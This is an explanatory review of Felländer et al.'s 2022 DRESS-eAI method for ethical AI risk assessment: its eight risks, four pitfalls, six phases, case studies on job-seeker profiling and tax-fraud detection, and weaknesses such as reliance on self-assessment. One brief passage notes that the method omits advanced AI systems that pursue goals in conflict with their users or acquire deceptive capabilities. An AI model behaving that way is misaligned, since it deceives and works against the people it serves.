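# Felländer et al. (2022): a data-driven method for assessing the ethical risks of AI

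## The problem the paper addresses and how its risk categories were made

*Achieving a Data-Driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI* is a paper by five researchers working in Sweden, published in the journal *Digital Society* in August 2022. It describes a procedure called DRESS-eAI, short for Data-driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI. An organisation that uses or plans to use an AI system can follow the procedure's six phases to find out how the system might harm people and society, and then reduce the danger. Each assessment covers one use case, meaning one AI system in one organisation for one purpose. "Data-driven" here means only that the assessors store the results of every assessment in a central database and use them to improve later ones.

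The lead author, Anna Felländer, is an economist. According to a biography from Chalmers University of Technology, she worked at the Swedish Ministry of Finance and the Prime Minister's Office, then was chief economist at Swedbank until 2016, when she began research on responsible AI at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Her co-authors are Jonathan Rebane (computer and systems sciences, Stockholm University), Stefan Larsson (technology and society, Lund University), Mattias Wiggberg (industrial engineering, KTH) and Fredrik Heintz (computer science, Linköping University).

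All five also list an affiliation with anch.AI, formerly the AI Sustainability Center. Felländer and Elaine Weidman Grunewald, former head of sustainability and public affairs at Ericsson, founded the Center in Stockholm in 2018. Its launch partners included Microsoft, the telecom operator Telia and KTH, as Brown reported in *New Global Hub Helps Companies Avoid the Ethical Pitfalls of AI* (2019). Weidman Grunewald told Brown that a risk-assessment framework would be among the Center's first tasks. Vinnova, the Swedish state innovation agency, funded part of the work, with SEK 480,000 for a first stage from April 2018 to January 2019 (Vinnova, *AI Ethics and Sustainability*) and SEK 10 million for a second stage that ended in May 2021 (Vinnova, *Framework for Sustainable AI*). The Center began as a think tank for research and consulting and turned to building a software platform in 2021,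 according to AI Magazine's *anch.AI*.

### The gap and the research question

Felländer and colleagues argue that companies and public bodies have little to help them manage the harm AI systems can do as they would manage any other risk. They cite a database with more than 1,400 reports of such harm. Many ethics guidelines existed by 2022, but critics found them too abstract. A bank cannot work out from a principle such as fairness which employee should check what, or when. Software tools addressed single technical problems, such as bias in a model's output, and left out the lawyers, managers and personnel staff whose decisions affect how a system works in practice. Earlier governance methods either served research projects or lacked validation and attention to human rights, and few proposals of any kind had been tested in a real organisation with real data.

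The authors therefore ask how to build a standard approach to ethical AI risk assessment that suits many kinds of organisation and the different functions inside each one. They added the condition about functions after posting a preprint under the same title (Felländer, Rebane and colleagues, 2021), in which the question mentioned "organizational demands" but did not include the word "cross-functional".

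Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, so that somebody can act before the harm occurs. An auditor compares a system or an organisation with a fixed standard, such as a law or an accounting rule, and reports whether it passes. Felländer and colleagues warn against confusing the two. DRESS-eAI is a method for assessing risk, so a client cannot expect it to test a model's error rates directly or check legal compliance in full.

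For the procedure itself they borrowed from ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization. The current edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), offers guidelines for identifying, analysing, evaluating, treating, monitoring and communicating risk in an organisation of any size or sector. Nobody can obtain a certificate for following it. Its appeal for the authors was familiarity, because risk managers already know the steps. (They worked from the 2009 edition, which ISO had replaced more than four years before their paper came out.)

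ISO 31000 does not list the harms that AI can do. It also treats risk as a threat to the organisation's own objectives, whereas Felländer and colleagues wanted society to be "the primary stakeholder". Much of the method's value therefore depends on its own categories and how the authors arrived at them.

### From a literature inventory to eight risks

The work started with a literature review, *Sustainable AI* (Larsson, Anneroth and colleagues, 2019), which surveyed what researchers knew about the ethical, social and legal problems of AI. Three of its six authors, Larsson, Felländer and Heintz, went on to write the DRESS-eAI paper. The other three worked at Ericsson Research and the Karolinska Institute, a medical university.

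In November 2018, Felländer et al. searched Web of Science, an index of scientific publications, for publications that combined a term for AI, such as "machine learning" or "robotics", with a term for ethics or law, such as "accountability". The search returned 2,706. To map the field, they counted which journals these publications cited together and which words occurred together. The journals fell into five clusters: law, psychology, computer science, medicine and social science. "Ethics" was among the most common concepts, while "accountability" and "social bias" came up less often. Much of the practical debate took place outside the journals, so the team also read reports by expert groups, research institutes and government agencies, and studied health care, telecoms and digital platforms more closely.

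Larsson and colleagues organised their findings under four problems: bias, accountability, abuse and malicious use, and transparency and explainability. Felländer and colleagues also concluded from the inventory that writers on AI ethics concentrated on technical risks and neglected organisational ones. They then listed eight risks, using what they describe as an initial evaluation and iterative expert reviews, and linked each risk to a right.

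| Risk | Right behind it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy intrusion | Privacy | Interfering with personal or sensitive data without regard to consent, to how others share or store the data, to the law or to people's other legitimate interests |
| Amplified discrimination | Fair treatment | Causing, maintaining or increasing prejudiced decisions or treatment on grounds such as race or sex |
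| Violation of autonomy and independent decision making | Autonomy | Changing people's behaviour without their consent, in ways that manipulate their decisions and social well-being |
| Social exclusion and segregation | Inclusion | Unfairly denying people resources, rights, goods or a part in ordinary economic, social, cultural or political life |
| Harm to safety | Physical safety | Physical harm from underdeveloped AI, where an organisation has been negligent |
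| Harm to security of information | Security of information | Damage from unauthorised access to private data, through faulty protection or through crime |
| Misinformation and disinformation | Being informed | Distributing, on purpose or not, information that people regard as false and harmful to society |
| Prevention of access to public service | Public service access | Contributing to a denial of public assistance or services |

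The authors cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), a 2016 literature review and a 2019 survey of ethics guidelines as support. They cite the Universal Declaration as a whole, without matching each right to an article. Most of the rights also appear in the Center's Declaration of Ethical AI, which Epicenter's *AI Sustainability Center* (2021) summarises as privacy, fairness, equality and inclusion, autonomy, security, and information.

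Some of the definitions are harder to apply than they look. The definition of harm to safety requires negligence, so it seems to exclude a physical injury caused by a system that its owner had tested carefully. The preprint's definition of misinformation referred to information that had "universally been declared as false", a condition that almost nothing meets. The journal version changed this to information "regarded as false", which is more usable but doesn't specify who must regard it as false.

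### Four pitfalls and four fundamentals

The eight risks describe harms. To find their causes, the authors brought experts together in Stockholm over several years from 2018 for round tables, panel discussions, seminars and joint analyses. They name 18 participating organisations: four technology companies (Ericsson, Google Sweden, Microsoft Sweden and Telia), five research institutions, three public bodies, two human rights organisations, a law firm, a consultancy, a start-up and the Swedish standards institute. Their counts of experts in 29 roles add up to 103. Board representatives of multinational companies are the largest group, with 11, followed by legal practitioners and machine-learning researchers, with 10 each. There were three human rights advocates, one children's rights advocate and one clinician. The list includes no trade union, consumer association or patient group, so the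 people AI systems assess were represented mainly by advocates.

The experts considered how each of the eight risks would appear in their own sector and then looked for root causes common to all sectors. They agreed on four, which the authors call pitfalls.

- *Misuse or overuse of data*: the system intrudes too far by using private data, other people turn it to purposes that nobody intended, or its own users misunderstand how to apply it.
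- *Bias of the creator*: developers build their own values into the system, knowingly or not, or lack the knowledge to foresee how it will work on a larger scale.
- *Immature data and AI*: the algorithm has had too little training or the data are unrepresentative, and the system gives wrong or unethical recommendations.
- *Data bias*: the available data do not accurately reflect reality, or "the preferred reality".

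Larsson and colleagues describe a recruitment tool at Amazon that ranked men above women and marked down applicants from universities with many female students. Records from a firm that has mostly hired men may accurately reflect its past, but a system that learns from them will still repeat a pattern the firm wants to end. Because the definition of bias refers to preferred reality, an assessor can call such data biased, although the definition does not settle whose preference counts.

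Two of the pitfalls, immature data and data bias, are hard to distinguish because both include unrepresentative data. Felländer and colleagues cite the same research under each, including a 2018 test in which commercial image-recognition systems made the most errors when classifying the gender of darker-skinned women. They acknowledge that the pitfalls may overlap.

The experts next discussed how an organisation can avoid the pitfalls and settled on four fundamentals, which the authors treat as minimum requirements.

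- *Accountability*: the organisation answers for its decisions and actions, and can justify them to partners, users and others who deal with the system.
- *Governance*: it sets policies, principles or protocols and continuously monitors whether people carry them out.
- *Explainability*: it can explain the system's decisions, and the data behind them, in non-technical terms that users and other stakeholders understand.
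- *Transparency*: someone can trace how and why the system reached a decision and, if it does harm, find the root cause.

Three of the fundamentals correspond to problems in the 2019 inventory, and the pitfalls cover bias, as one of the inventory's chapters did. Larsson and colleagues also devoted a chapter to malicious use, with examples including automated hacking, hijacked vehicles and election botnets. The DRESS-eAI paper keeps little of that chapter beyond the clause about unintended purposes in its definition of misuse.

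### How firm the derivation is

The pitfalls are older than the paper's account of years of exercises suggests. Vinnova's record of the first project, last updated on 8 January 2019, lists misuse of data and AI, bias of the creator, immature AI and data bias. Brown reported the same four that month. The project team had held seminars and round tables by then, so early discussions with experts may well have produced the list. But it existed within nine months of the project's start, and before Larsson and colleagues published their inventory in April 2019. The later exercises didn't add or remove any items. The first list may have been right, or later participants who were given the four headings may mostly have sorted their concerns under them.

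Two further steps were meant to guard against this. The lead researchers carried out a content analysis of the notes from the exercises, which normally means labelling passages of text and grouping the labels into themes. They then shared the notes with "20 independent experts groups" and worked the responses into the definitions. Neither step appears in the preprint, which has the same eight pitfalls and fundamentals. The published version adds a clause about users who misunderstand a system and a condition that explanations and transparency should reach a level suited to the context. These additions, which may have come from the extra work, are useful refinements of wording but don't change the categories.

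The word "independent" needs care, because at least ten of the 18 participating organisations had ties to the Center. KTH's page *AI Sustainability Center (AISC)* lists seven of them (Cirio, Google Sweden, the Karolinska Institute, Malmö, Stockholm, Sana Labs and Telia) as members of the Vinnova-funded project. Microsoft and KTH were partners at the launch, and Telecom Drive's *Telia Company Establishes AI Sustainability Center in Stockholm* names the Swedish tax authority among the agencies involved. The authors drew the 20 groups from their own list of these 18 organisations, and they do not explain how 18 became 20. Asking participants whether a summary reflects what they said is a respectable check in qualitative research because it catches misreadings, but it cannot show whether different experts would have arrived at different categories.

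An outsider also cannot repeat the analysis. Felländer and colleagues publish no coding scheme (the list of labels and the rules for applying them), no measure of how often two researchers labelled the same passage alike, and no record of disagreements or rejected categories. They withhold the underlying data because they granted privacy rights to the participating organisations. That is an understandable reason to withhold the notes, but they could publish a coding scheme without identifying anyone. The sixteen categories are therefore best read as the considered judgement of a large and varied group of Swedish professionals, many of them close to the project.

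### What the eight risks leave out

Felländer et al. also want their categories to be exhaustive, and say that they are still collecting evidence from use cases to achieve this. For comparison, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, searched systematically for existing classifications of AI risk and sorted the risks they found into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Their analysis covers 1,612 risks from 65 documents, and the online version has since grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* The public database includes a quotation and page number for each risk, so readers can check how it was classified.

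| Domain in the MIT repository | Share of the 65 documents that cover it | Nearest match among the eight risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | Amplified discrimination; nothing on toxic content |
| Privacy and security | 68% | Privacy intrusion; harm to security of information |
| Misinformation | 46% | Misinformation and disinformation |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 71% | Disinformation and criminal access to data only |
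| Human-computer interaction | 49% | Violation of autonomy; nothing on overreliance |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 76% | Social exclusion, in part |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 75% | Harm to safety, where negligence leads to physical harm |

The eight risks match the repository's subdomains well on privacy, discrimination and misinformation. Felländer and colleagues also include the denial of public services, which has no subdomain of its own in the repository. If a benefits system wrongly refused every applicant, it would not be discriminating, but an assessor using the eight risks would still identify the harm.

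The list's gaps are in the three domains that the literature covers most. It omits fraud, cyberattacks and weapons, as well as the energy use of data centres, the loss or worsening of jobs and the concentration of economic power. It also omits advanced systems that pursue goals in conflict with those of their users or acquire dangerous capabilities such as deception. By a rough count, its eight risks touch eight or nine of the 24 subdomains. That is far from exhaustive, though Slattery and colleagues found an average of only eight subdomains per document and a maximum of 19.

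The eight risks omit some harms partly because Felländer and colleagues deliberately limited their study to harm that nobody intends. That is a sensible place for a city or an employer to begin when examining its own software, but it excludes a large share of the field. Slattery and colleagues classed 34% of the risks in their database as intentional and 35% as unintentional, with the rest unspecified. The limit does not explain every omission, however. A company that buys a scheduling system seldom intends to raise emissions or make its employees' jobs worse, and a developer whose model learns the wrong goal did not intend that either. Harms of this kind fall within the study's scope, yet the eight risks give an assessor no heading for most of them.

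## How an assessment runs, from scoping to review

An assessor applies these categories in six phases, lettered A to F. Felländer and colleagues describe each phase first in general terms, so that any organisation could build its own version, and then as they carry it out themselves. Nearly all the detail, including the questionnaire of more than 150 questions, concerns their own version, where an outside team runs the workshops and keeps the records, while the client's staff supply most of the information.

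| Phase | What goes in | Who does the work | What comes out | Nearest step in ISO 31000:2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Scoping | Policies, values and a technical description of the system | Assessors and client staff | A definition of the use case and a project team | Establishing the context |
| B. Risk scan | The use-case definition | Staff in eight roles | A profile of weak points and a gap analysis | Risk identification (sources of risk) |
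| C. Risk assessment | The profile | Assessors and a cross-functional group of staff | Risk scenarios in order of priority | Risk identification (events), analysis and evaluation |
| D. Mitigation | The priority scenarios | Assessors and the staff who become risk owners | A plan of measures with owners | Risk treatment |
| E. Stakeholder engagement | The plan | Assessors and selected stakeholders | A report of concerns and perhaps a revised plan | Communication and consultation |
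| F. Review | The results of phases A to E | Assessors, and staff who repeat the scan | A second profile and recommendations | Monitoring and review |

The authors do not match the phases to the standard's steps one by one, so the last column pairs them by content.

### Scoping

In phase A the assessors hold workshops with the client to choose a use case and describe it using a fixed template. They also send out three surveys, one on general facts such as the organisation's size and sector, one on its readiness for AI with high ethical risks, and one on the system itself.

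Suppose a bank plans to use a model to recommend which loan applications to accept. Its scoping document would describe the model's purpose, the ten years of loan records used to build it, the loan officers who will see the recommendations, and the bank's published promise to treat applicants fairly.

The 2009 edition of the ISO standard advises organisations to set risk criteria before they assess anything. They should decide how they will define likelihood, how they will determine the level of a risk, and what level they will tolerate. Felländer and colleagues list no such criteria among the products of phase A. The bank's team could therefore reach phase C without having decided how many wrongful refusals are too many. If it decides after seeing its own results, it will find it easy to choose a limit that favours the project.

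### The risk scan

Eight kinds of staff answer the questionnaire in phase B: technical, legal, risk, compliance, communications, sustainability and personnel staff, and a "business owner" from the operation that uses the system. They answer each question with "yes", "in progress", "not sure" or "no". The assessors have tagged each question with one pitfall, one fundamental and one role. The paper includes these five examples, shortened here.

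| Question | Role | Fundamental | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have you tested the results for fairness to different groups, for instance by comparing error rates? | Technical | Governance | Data bias |
| Have you defined human bias for this system in light of your values or policies? | Sustainability | Explainability | Bias of the creator |
| Are you confident that you could detect a malfunction and shut the system down before it did harm? | Business owner | Governance | Misuse or overuse of data |
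| Can outsiders easily find your explanations of the system, and are they clear? | Communications | Transparency | Misuse or overuse of data |
| Does someone decide when the algorithm is ready for the market? | Technical | Accountability | Immature data and AI |

Dividing the questions by role makes sense because a lawyer can't report on error rates, and a developer may not know what the company has told its customers. The authors also hope the division will make departments work together, because the experts they consulted had complained that few organisations had cross-functional teams for AI ethics.

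Some of the tags are odd, though. The communications question is about clear explanations for outsiders, which is close to the authors' own definition of explainability, yet they tag it as transparency. The question about defining human bias seems to be a policy matter that belongs under governance, but they tag it as explainability. This matters because the assessors add up the answers by tag. If an organisation's explanations are poor, the weakness could appear under a different heading and lead the organisation to fix the wrong thing.

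Many questions could carry two or three pitfall tags because the pitfalls overlap, but the authors allow only one for simplicity. They assigned each pitfall to part of the AI life cycle, the sequence of steps from planning a system to running it, and each question gets the pitfall that belongs to its stage. This makes the tagging consistent, but a tag chosen this way mainly records when a weakness arises, whereas the authors define a pitfall as a root cause. For example, if the bank's loan records went out of date two years after launch, the cause would be unrepresentative data, but a question about checking for this would carry whichever pitfall covers the running of the system.

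The scan's 150 questions cover four pitfalls and four fundamentals, which make 16 pairs. If the questions are spread evenly, each pair gets about nine and each of the eight roles gets about 19, but each of the 128 combinations of pair and role gets only about 1.2. The scan can therefore give a reasonable picture of, say, governance as a whole. It can't show much about how the legal department sees governance in relation to data bias, because that result would usually rest on one person's answer to one question.

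Spreading the questions evenly is a decision about priorities. Felländer and colleagues want to treat every pitfall and fundamental as equally important so that the scan covers the whole field, but in a particular use case they seldom will be. Data bias is a far greater danger in a lending model than in software that schedules the cleaning of the bank's offices, yet both would get the same balance of questions. The workshop in phase C has to correct for this.

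The authors publish an example of a summary by fundamental, but no weights or formula for turning answers into scores. The choice of scoring rule can change the result considerably. For example, the bank's staff might answer the nine questions on governance and data bias with four "yes", two "in progress", one "not sure" and two "no". If only "yes" counts, the bank scores 44%. If "in progress" earns half a point, it scores 56%, and if the assessors also leave out the "not sure", it scores 63%. An outsider who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which rule produced it. "Not sure" is especially hard to score because it may mean that the respondent doesn't know or that nobody in the organisation does.

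### Comparing stated principles with answers

The assessors use the same answers for a gap analysis. They link each of the organisation's own AI principles to the relevant questions in the scan and show how far the answers are consistent with it. For example, the bank's promise of fair treatment might correspond to six questions, and its staff might have answered "yes" to two, "in progress" to one and "no" to three. The board that approved the promise would then learn that the people building the model had done only part of what it implies.

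The gap analysis is one of the more useful parts of the method because it holds an organisation to what it has already said in public. Felländer and colleagues argue that principles have little effect unless managers connect them to accountability, incentives and daily work, monitor them, and attach consequences to breaches. A gap analysis helps with the monitoring, but it can only find gaps between an organisation's practice and its stated principles. If a bank never promised to explain its refusals, the analysis won't count a missing explanation as a gap. Somebody must also decide which questions a broad word such as "fair" covers, and the paper gives no rule for that.

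### From a "no" to a measure with an owner

In phase C, the assessors and a cross-functional group of staff turn the profile into risk scenarios, adding interviews where they need more information. They tag each scenario with one pitfall, one fundamental and one or more of the eight risks. Then they judge each scenario's likelihood and severity and place it on a heat map, a grid with the most likely and most severe scenarios in one corner.

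At the invented bank, the technical lead has answered "no" to the question about testing for fairness. In the workshop, a loan officer says that the bank has lent to few recent immigrants. The group writes a scenario in which the model rejects immigrants who would have repaid, because its training data includes too few of them to predict who will repay. They tag the scenario with data bias and governance, and with the risks of amplified discrimination and social exclusion. They consider it likely and severe, so they make it a priority.

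The ratings are qualitative, which ISO allows, along with semi-quantitative and quantitative analysis. But ISO also says decision-makers should know how confident the analysts are and where experts disagree. Felländer and colleagues don't describe the scale behind the ratings or what a group does when its members disagree. A second group could therefore place the same scenario elsewhere on the map, and there would be no basis for calling either group wrong.

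Phase D produces measures against the priority scenarios. A measure can address the root cause or limit the effect, and it can apply to the assessed system or to the whole organisation. The paper's examples include synthetic data (artificial records that reduce bias or protect privacy), new legal documents, training, and an ethics board. Each measure gets the same kinds of tags as a scenario. The organisation also appoints risk owners and plans how to follow up the work.

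The bank decides that its developers will compare error rates between immigrants and other applicants before every release, and that a loan officer will review each refusal of a recent immigrant. The head of credit models becomes the owner of the risk. ISO defines a risk owner as someone with the accountability and authority to manage a risk, so a junior analyst with no power to delay the launch would not qualify.

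### When affected people are heard

The assessors consult people outside the project only in phase E. They choose which stakeholders to approach and what to ask them, collect their views in workshops or through existing channels, and write a report. The organisation may then change its plan.

In ISO's 2009 edition, communication and consultation run through the entire process. ISO defines consultation as a two-way exchange that takes place before a decision, and counts anyone the decision can affect as a stakeholder. It lists stakeholders' views among the things to consider when setting risk criteria. It describes consultation as "an input to decision making, not joint decision making", so outsiders don't get a vote, but their input should still come early. DRESS-eAI has the same component but puts it fifth, after staff have described the system, imagined the harms, ranked them and chosen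 the remedies.

Felländer and colleagues ask the team to identify key stakeholders in phase A, and in phase C to consider whom each scenario might hurt, but the team discusses these people without consulting them. ISO warns that a risk missed at the identification stage will be missing from all later analysis. Suppose an advice centre for immigrants tells the bank in phase E that many of its clients never reach the model, because the online form requires an identity number they don't yet have. Neither of the bank's measures would help them. The bank could return to phase C and write a new scenario, but by then the old plan has a budget, an owner and a launch date.

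The general description of phase E focuses on the people affected by the mitigation activities, who aren't quite the same group as the people affected by the AI system. This has some value because, as ISO notes, treating one risk can create another. To compare error rates, for example, the bank would have to record who is an immigrant, which raises a privacy problem. Taken literally, however, the wording would let an organisation consult people about its remedies without asking them about the system.

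Felländer et al. acknowledge that meaningful involvement is difficult. They recommend a free digital version of DRESS-eAI to organisations that lack the money or expertise for a full assessment. This version does not fully support phase E, so the organisations with the fewest resources are the least likely to hear from outsiders.

The age of the standard does not explain the late consultation, because neither the edition cited nor the newer 2018 edition supports leaving consultation until after the remedies are chosen. ISO's 2018 edition was already out when the Vinnova-funded project began. It keeps the same basic steps but puts more emphasis on repeating and revising them. As the American Society of Safety Professionals points out, it also has stakeholders communicating and consulting throughout. If Felländer and colleagues had cited it, the phases would look much the same. ISO confirmed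 the 2018 edition in 2023, and by January 2026 a further revision had reached the committee-draft stage.

### Review and the shared database

In phase F the assessors report their findings, recommend improvements to the organisation's internal rules and collect comments on whether the assessment made a difference. Staff also take the risk scan again so the assessors can track the effect of the measures over time. At the bank, the technical lead now answers "yes" to the question about fairness testing.

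All the structured answers go into a central database, which is why the method is called "data-driven". Questions from phase B, scenarios from phase C and measures from phase D are each tagged with a pitfall and a fundamental, so an assessor can search across all three. For example, if a new client had many "no" answers under governance and data bias, the assessor could look up which scenarios earlier clients with the same pattern had identified and which measures they had chosen. Scenarios and measures are also tagged with the eight risks. Questions are not, so an assessor can link a "no" to a particular harm, such as discrimination, only through the question's pitfall and fundamental.

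Felländer and colleagues want to use the records to compare organisations within and across sectors, to find faulty questions, and to tailor the questionnaire so that clients spend less time on it. They also mention statistical analysis and AI modelling. All of this requires many assessments. They say that they draw on the database "after a sufficient data collection period", but do not say how many use cases would be sufficient. With 16 pairs of tags and eight risks, there are 128 possible links between them. A few dozen assessments would leave many of these links with hardly any examples, and recommendations based on them would have little statistical support.

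### When staff assess themselves

The most serious weakness is that almost everything in the database starts as an employee's statement about their own organisation. People misread questions, guess, or remember a plan as if it were a result. They may also have a reason to say what others want to hear, particularly if a "no" would delay a project they have worked on for a year. Similarly, the question to the business owner about shutting the system down records the owner's confidence, which may be very high even if they have never tried to do it.

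The repeat scan makes this worse. Staff may answer "no" in the first scan and "yes" in the repeat, after the organisation has adopted a measure. The database then shows an improvement following the measure, which is a reason to recommend the same measure to the next client. If the "yes" was mistaken, later steps may not reveal the error. Felländer and colleagues acknowledge that their version may be prone to closed feedback loops that wrongly confirm its own effectiveness.

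Assessors may learn very little even from an honest answer. Suppose the bank's developers test the model on past borrowers who repaid their loans, and find that it would have refused 20% of the recent immigrants and 5% of everyone else. Because they ran the test, they can correctly answer "yes" to the question and improve the score, even if nobody fixes the model and applicants are no better off.

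The authors offer three remedies. They already collect qualitative feedback from the client's stakeholders, which can reveal that a measure exists only on paper, though some of it will come from the staff who filled in the scan. They also advise having several people answer the same question and then comparing the answers. That would catch one person's mistake but not a belief or an interest that the whole team shares. Their best suggestion is an independent review of the answers, especially if the reviewer may ask for documents or test results. But they recommend this only as a check on data quality, and none of the six phases requires it.

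The workshops also provide some protection. Felländer and colleagues stress that DRESS-eAI is more than a checklist, and a loan officer who hears a developer say "yes" in phase C can object. How often this happens will depend on who attends and how freely they can speak.

Jacqui Ayling and Adriane Chapman had criticised self-assessment before the paper came out, in a review summarised by Dotan (2021) in *Putting AI ethics to work*. They went through 169 documents on AI ethics available by the end of 2020 and found concrete tools in 39 of them. Nearly all the tools were for internal self-assessment, generally with no requirement to publish the results. Developers used them and managers or elected officials received the output, while citizens, customers and marginalised groups rarely took part. Ayling and Chapman warned that without outside oversight organisations could slip into a "checklist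 mentality" and settle for token gestures. They did not judge DRESS-eAI, because their collection ended before Felländer and colleagues posted their preprint. Part of the criticism does not apply to it, since an outside team leads the assessment and the method includes phase E. But the client still supplies the answers, and the method does not require the client to publish anything.

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, reached a similar view from a later sample. In November 2022 they searched for risk assessment frameworks in practical use and selected 16 from governments, companies and non-governmental organisations. They excluded academic papers, and DRESS-eAI is not among the 16. Thirteen of the frameworks set out a definite procedure, and all of those relied on some kind of questionnaire or checklist. Xia and colleagues concluded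 that assessors' own beliefs and experience could bias the results, and they called for objective tools and techniques to supplement the answers.

DRESS-eAI does rather well on their other criteria. Only one of the 16 frameworks specified which stakeholders should answer the questions at each stage, and only five clearly specified mitigation, whereas DRESS-eAI assigns every question to a role and devotes a whole phase to measures. Just two of the 16 addressed the risks that remain after mitigation or arise from it, which DRESS-eAI at least raises in phase E. But like nearly all of them, it has the fault of relying on subjective answers. The bank could easily correct part of this by storing the two refusal rates, 20% and 5%, next to the technical lead's "yes". The repeat scan would then show whether the difference had shrunk.

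## What the trials in organisations showed

Felländer and colleagues tried the method in case studies at two organisations, which they don't name. One was developing a tool to classify job seekers, and the other was considering a tool to detect tax fraud. The authors present the cases as evidence that the method is effective and feasible, and they changed the method in response to each.

### A tool for classifying job seekers

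The first system predicts how far a job seeker is from the labour market, or roughly how hard it will be for them to find work. It uses a deep-learning model (a neural network with many layers) with 64 inputs covering hiring, education, language proficiency and the state of the labour market. New job seekers filled in a self-assessment survey, while the system used stored records for people the organisation already knew. Fixed rules turned each prediction into one of three categories, and a caseworker could move the person to another.

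An early concern was that the system might discriminate against sensitive groups such as foreign-born women. After phases A to C, the assessors concluded that it was exposed mainly to two pitfalls, bias of the creator and data bias, and that accountability and governance were weak. They rated nine risk scenarios as likely and severe, and found measures and an owner for each. The paper doesn't describe any of the nine scenarios.

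Felländer et al. give examples of what the project team changed. The team redesigned the caseworkers' screen to prevent misuse of the predictions and wrote statements of the system's purpose for different audiences. It also added methods for explaining the output and defined what needed explaining, and to whom. According to the paper, the organisation could then scale up the system. The assessment had also shown that nobody was responsible for an ethical AI framework, so the organisation set up a permanent cross-functional group to support its AI developers.

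These changes are sensible, but none deals directly with the concern about foreign-born women. A better screen and an explanation may help a caseworker notice a bad prediction, but they don't make the model more accurate for people whom the training data represent poorly. The team may have taken other measures that the paper doesn't mention. However, Felländer et al. say the organisation still needed an approach to fairness for its future AI systems, so it was apparently ready to expand this system before settling how to judge fairness in general.

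The case improved the method in two ways. The assessors began to separate measures for one system from measures for the whole organisation, and what a project team can do itself from what permanent departments must change. They also added the "business owner" to the roles in the risk scan. Many risks had come from poor collaboration with the unit that would use the system, or from a lack of instructions to it, and the original questionnaire had no role for that unit. This is probably the most convincing example of the method improving through use.

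### A planned system for detecting tax fraud

The second system was only an idea when the assessment began. It would monitor transactions on online marketplaces and use information about the transaction and the individual to select which ones to review for possible tax fraud. The software would run inside the marketplace companies' computer environments.

The assessors found that the organisation had no clear strategy for ethical AI, no systematic way of handling ethical risks, nobody accountable for them and no ability to monitor AI systems. It also needed training and a central steering committee. A year later it had an ethical AI policy and a plan to establish the committee.

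Most of these weaknesses would have mattered for any AI system the organisation built. The assessors also reported a large exposure to data bias and bias of the creator. Because the system was still at the idea stage, this probably refers to missing safeguards rather than measured errors. The authors report no risk scenarios specific to the fraud detector, such as what would happen to an honest seller whom it repeatedly selected for review. Such scenarios would have been useful at this stage, because an organisation can change or drop a plan far more cheaply than a finished system.

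This case led the assessors to run two scans, one for the organisation and one for the use case, and to add the organisational survey in phase A. They also drew a clearer distinction between transparency and explainability.

### How the survey questions changed

Felländer and colleagues recorded feedback on the questionnaire and revised it as they went. Three of their examples of these changes are shortened here.

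| Original question | Revised question | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do the demographic groups in your data represent the reality you want to reflect? | Do they represent the population where you use the system? | The original was ambiguous, and technical staff needed more exact terms |
| Do you tell stakeholders on what biases and values you selected the data? | Do you tell them on what grounds you selected it? | Respondents thought it was about human bias |
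| Do you have an automated process for validating data? | Do you have an automated process with human oversight? | Respondents did not see that the question was meant to reveal a lack of oversight |

The last change also affects the database. Under the old wording, an organisation that checked its data automatically with no human involved would answer "yes" and probably think this was good, but the authors considered that arrangement a weakness and wanted the question to reveal it. Answers to the old and new wordings therefore mean different things, and the authors don't explain how they treat the old answers when they compare clients.

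The first revision is clearer but narrower. The original wording allowed for the "preferred reality" in the definition of data bias. Under the new wording, a team can answer "yes" if its records match the population, even if those records reflect years of employers passing over foreign-born women.

Felländer et al. also removed a question about diversity policy that overlapped with another, and added one about the product owner's involvement. Any questionnaire designer should make such corrections, but they are a modest form of "data-driven" refinement. Felländer et al. refer to group-level evidence but do not say how many use cases or respondents it came from, and they did not check whether people understood the new questions better. They also report no results from statistical analysis or AI modelling of the database.

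### How strong the evidence is

Felländer and colleagues write that DRESS-eAI has "proven to work in terms of real-world implementation" over three years. The case studies support this in the sense that organisations can carry out an assessment and act on it, but they don't establish that anyone was treated better as a result.

The repeat scan in phase F should produce scores from before and after the measures, but the authors publish none for either case. They have no comparison group, such as similar organisations that used a short checklist or nothing. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the assessment led to the second organisation's new policy. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act gave many organisations a reason to write such policies, and the authors don't say when the assessment took place. They report no measured effect on job seekers and no results from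 stakeholder engagement in either case. They publish no statistics across their clients, and the underlying data are closed.

Both assessments identified the same two pitfalls, data bias and bias of the creator. These pitfalls may be common, or the questionnaire may tend to flag them regardless of the system being assessed. With only two cases and no scores, there isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

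All five authors are affiliated with anch.AI, which carries out assessments using the method, but they declare no competing interests. The people who developed the method also evaluated it, and they mention no outside evaluator. The case studies are therefore best read as developers' reports from practice.

### What changed between preprint and publication

Felländer and colleagues reported the same outcomes for both cases in their November 2021 preprint as in the journal article, but the preprint had no section on limitations. They added one for the journal, along with a comparison with other frameworks and statements on funding and interests. They had already warned about closed feedback loops in the preprint. In the journal article they also recommended checks on the answers and acknowledged that the method best suits organisations with at least basic experience of AI.

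The authors toned down some claims in the journal version. They had called the method "unique" but now wrote that it was unique to their knowledge, and they described its compatibility with every stage of an AI system's life as an aim. However, they also added the sentence saying that the method had proven to work.

Two smaller edits between the preprint and the published paper affect how a reader understands the method and its results. The authors removed a sentence saying that a caseworker's ability to change a job seeker's category depended on the outcome of the profiling, so the published text gives the impression that a caseworker could always overrule the system. In the preprint, the general description of phase E referred to people affected by the organisation's activities, which plainly included those the AI system assesses. The published version refers only to people affected by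 the mitigation activities.

### A similar tool at the Public Employment Service

The first organisation may have been Arbetsförmedlingen, the Swedish Public Employment Service. It announced a three-year partnership with the AI Sustainability Center that would include joint projects using the Center's framework. The agency also has a profiling tool that helps decide who can join Prepare and Match, a programme in which private providers offer job seekers training or guidance. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* (Berman, 2024) examined the version of the tool that the agency launched in 2020.

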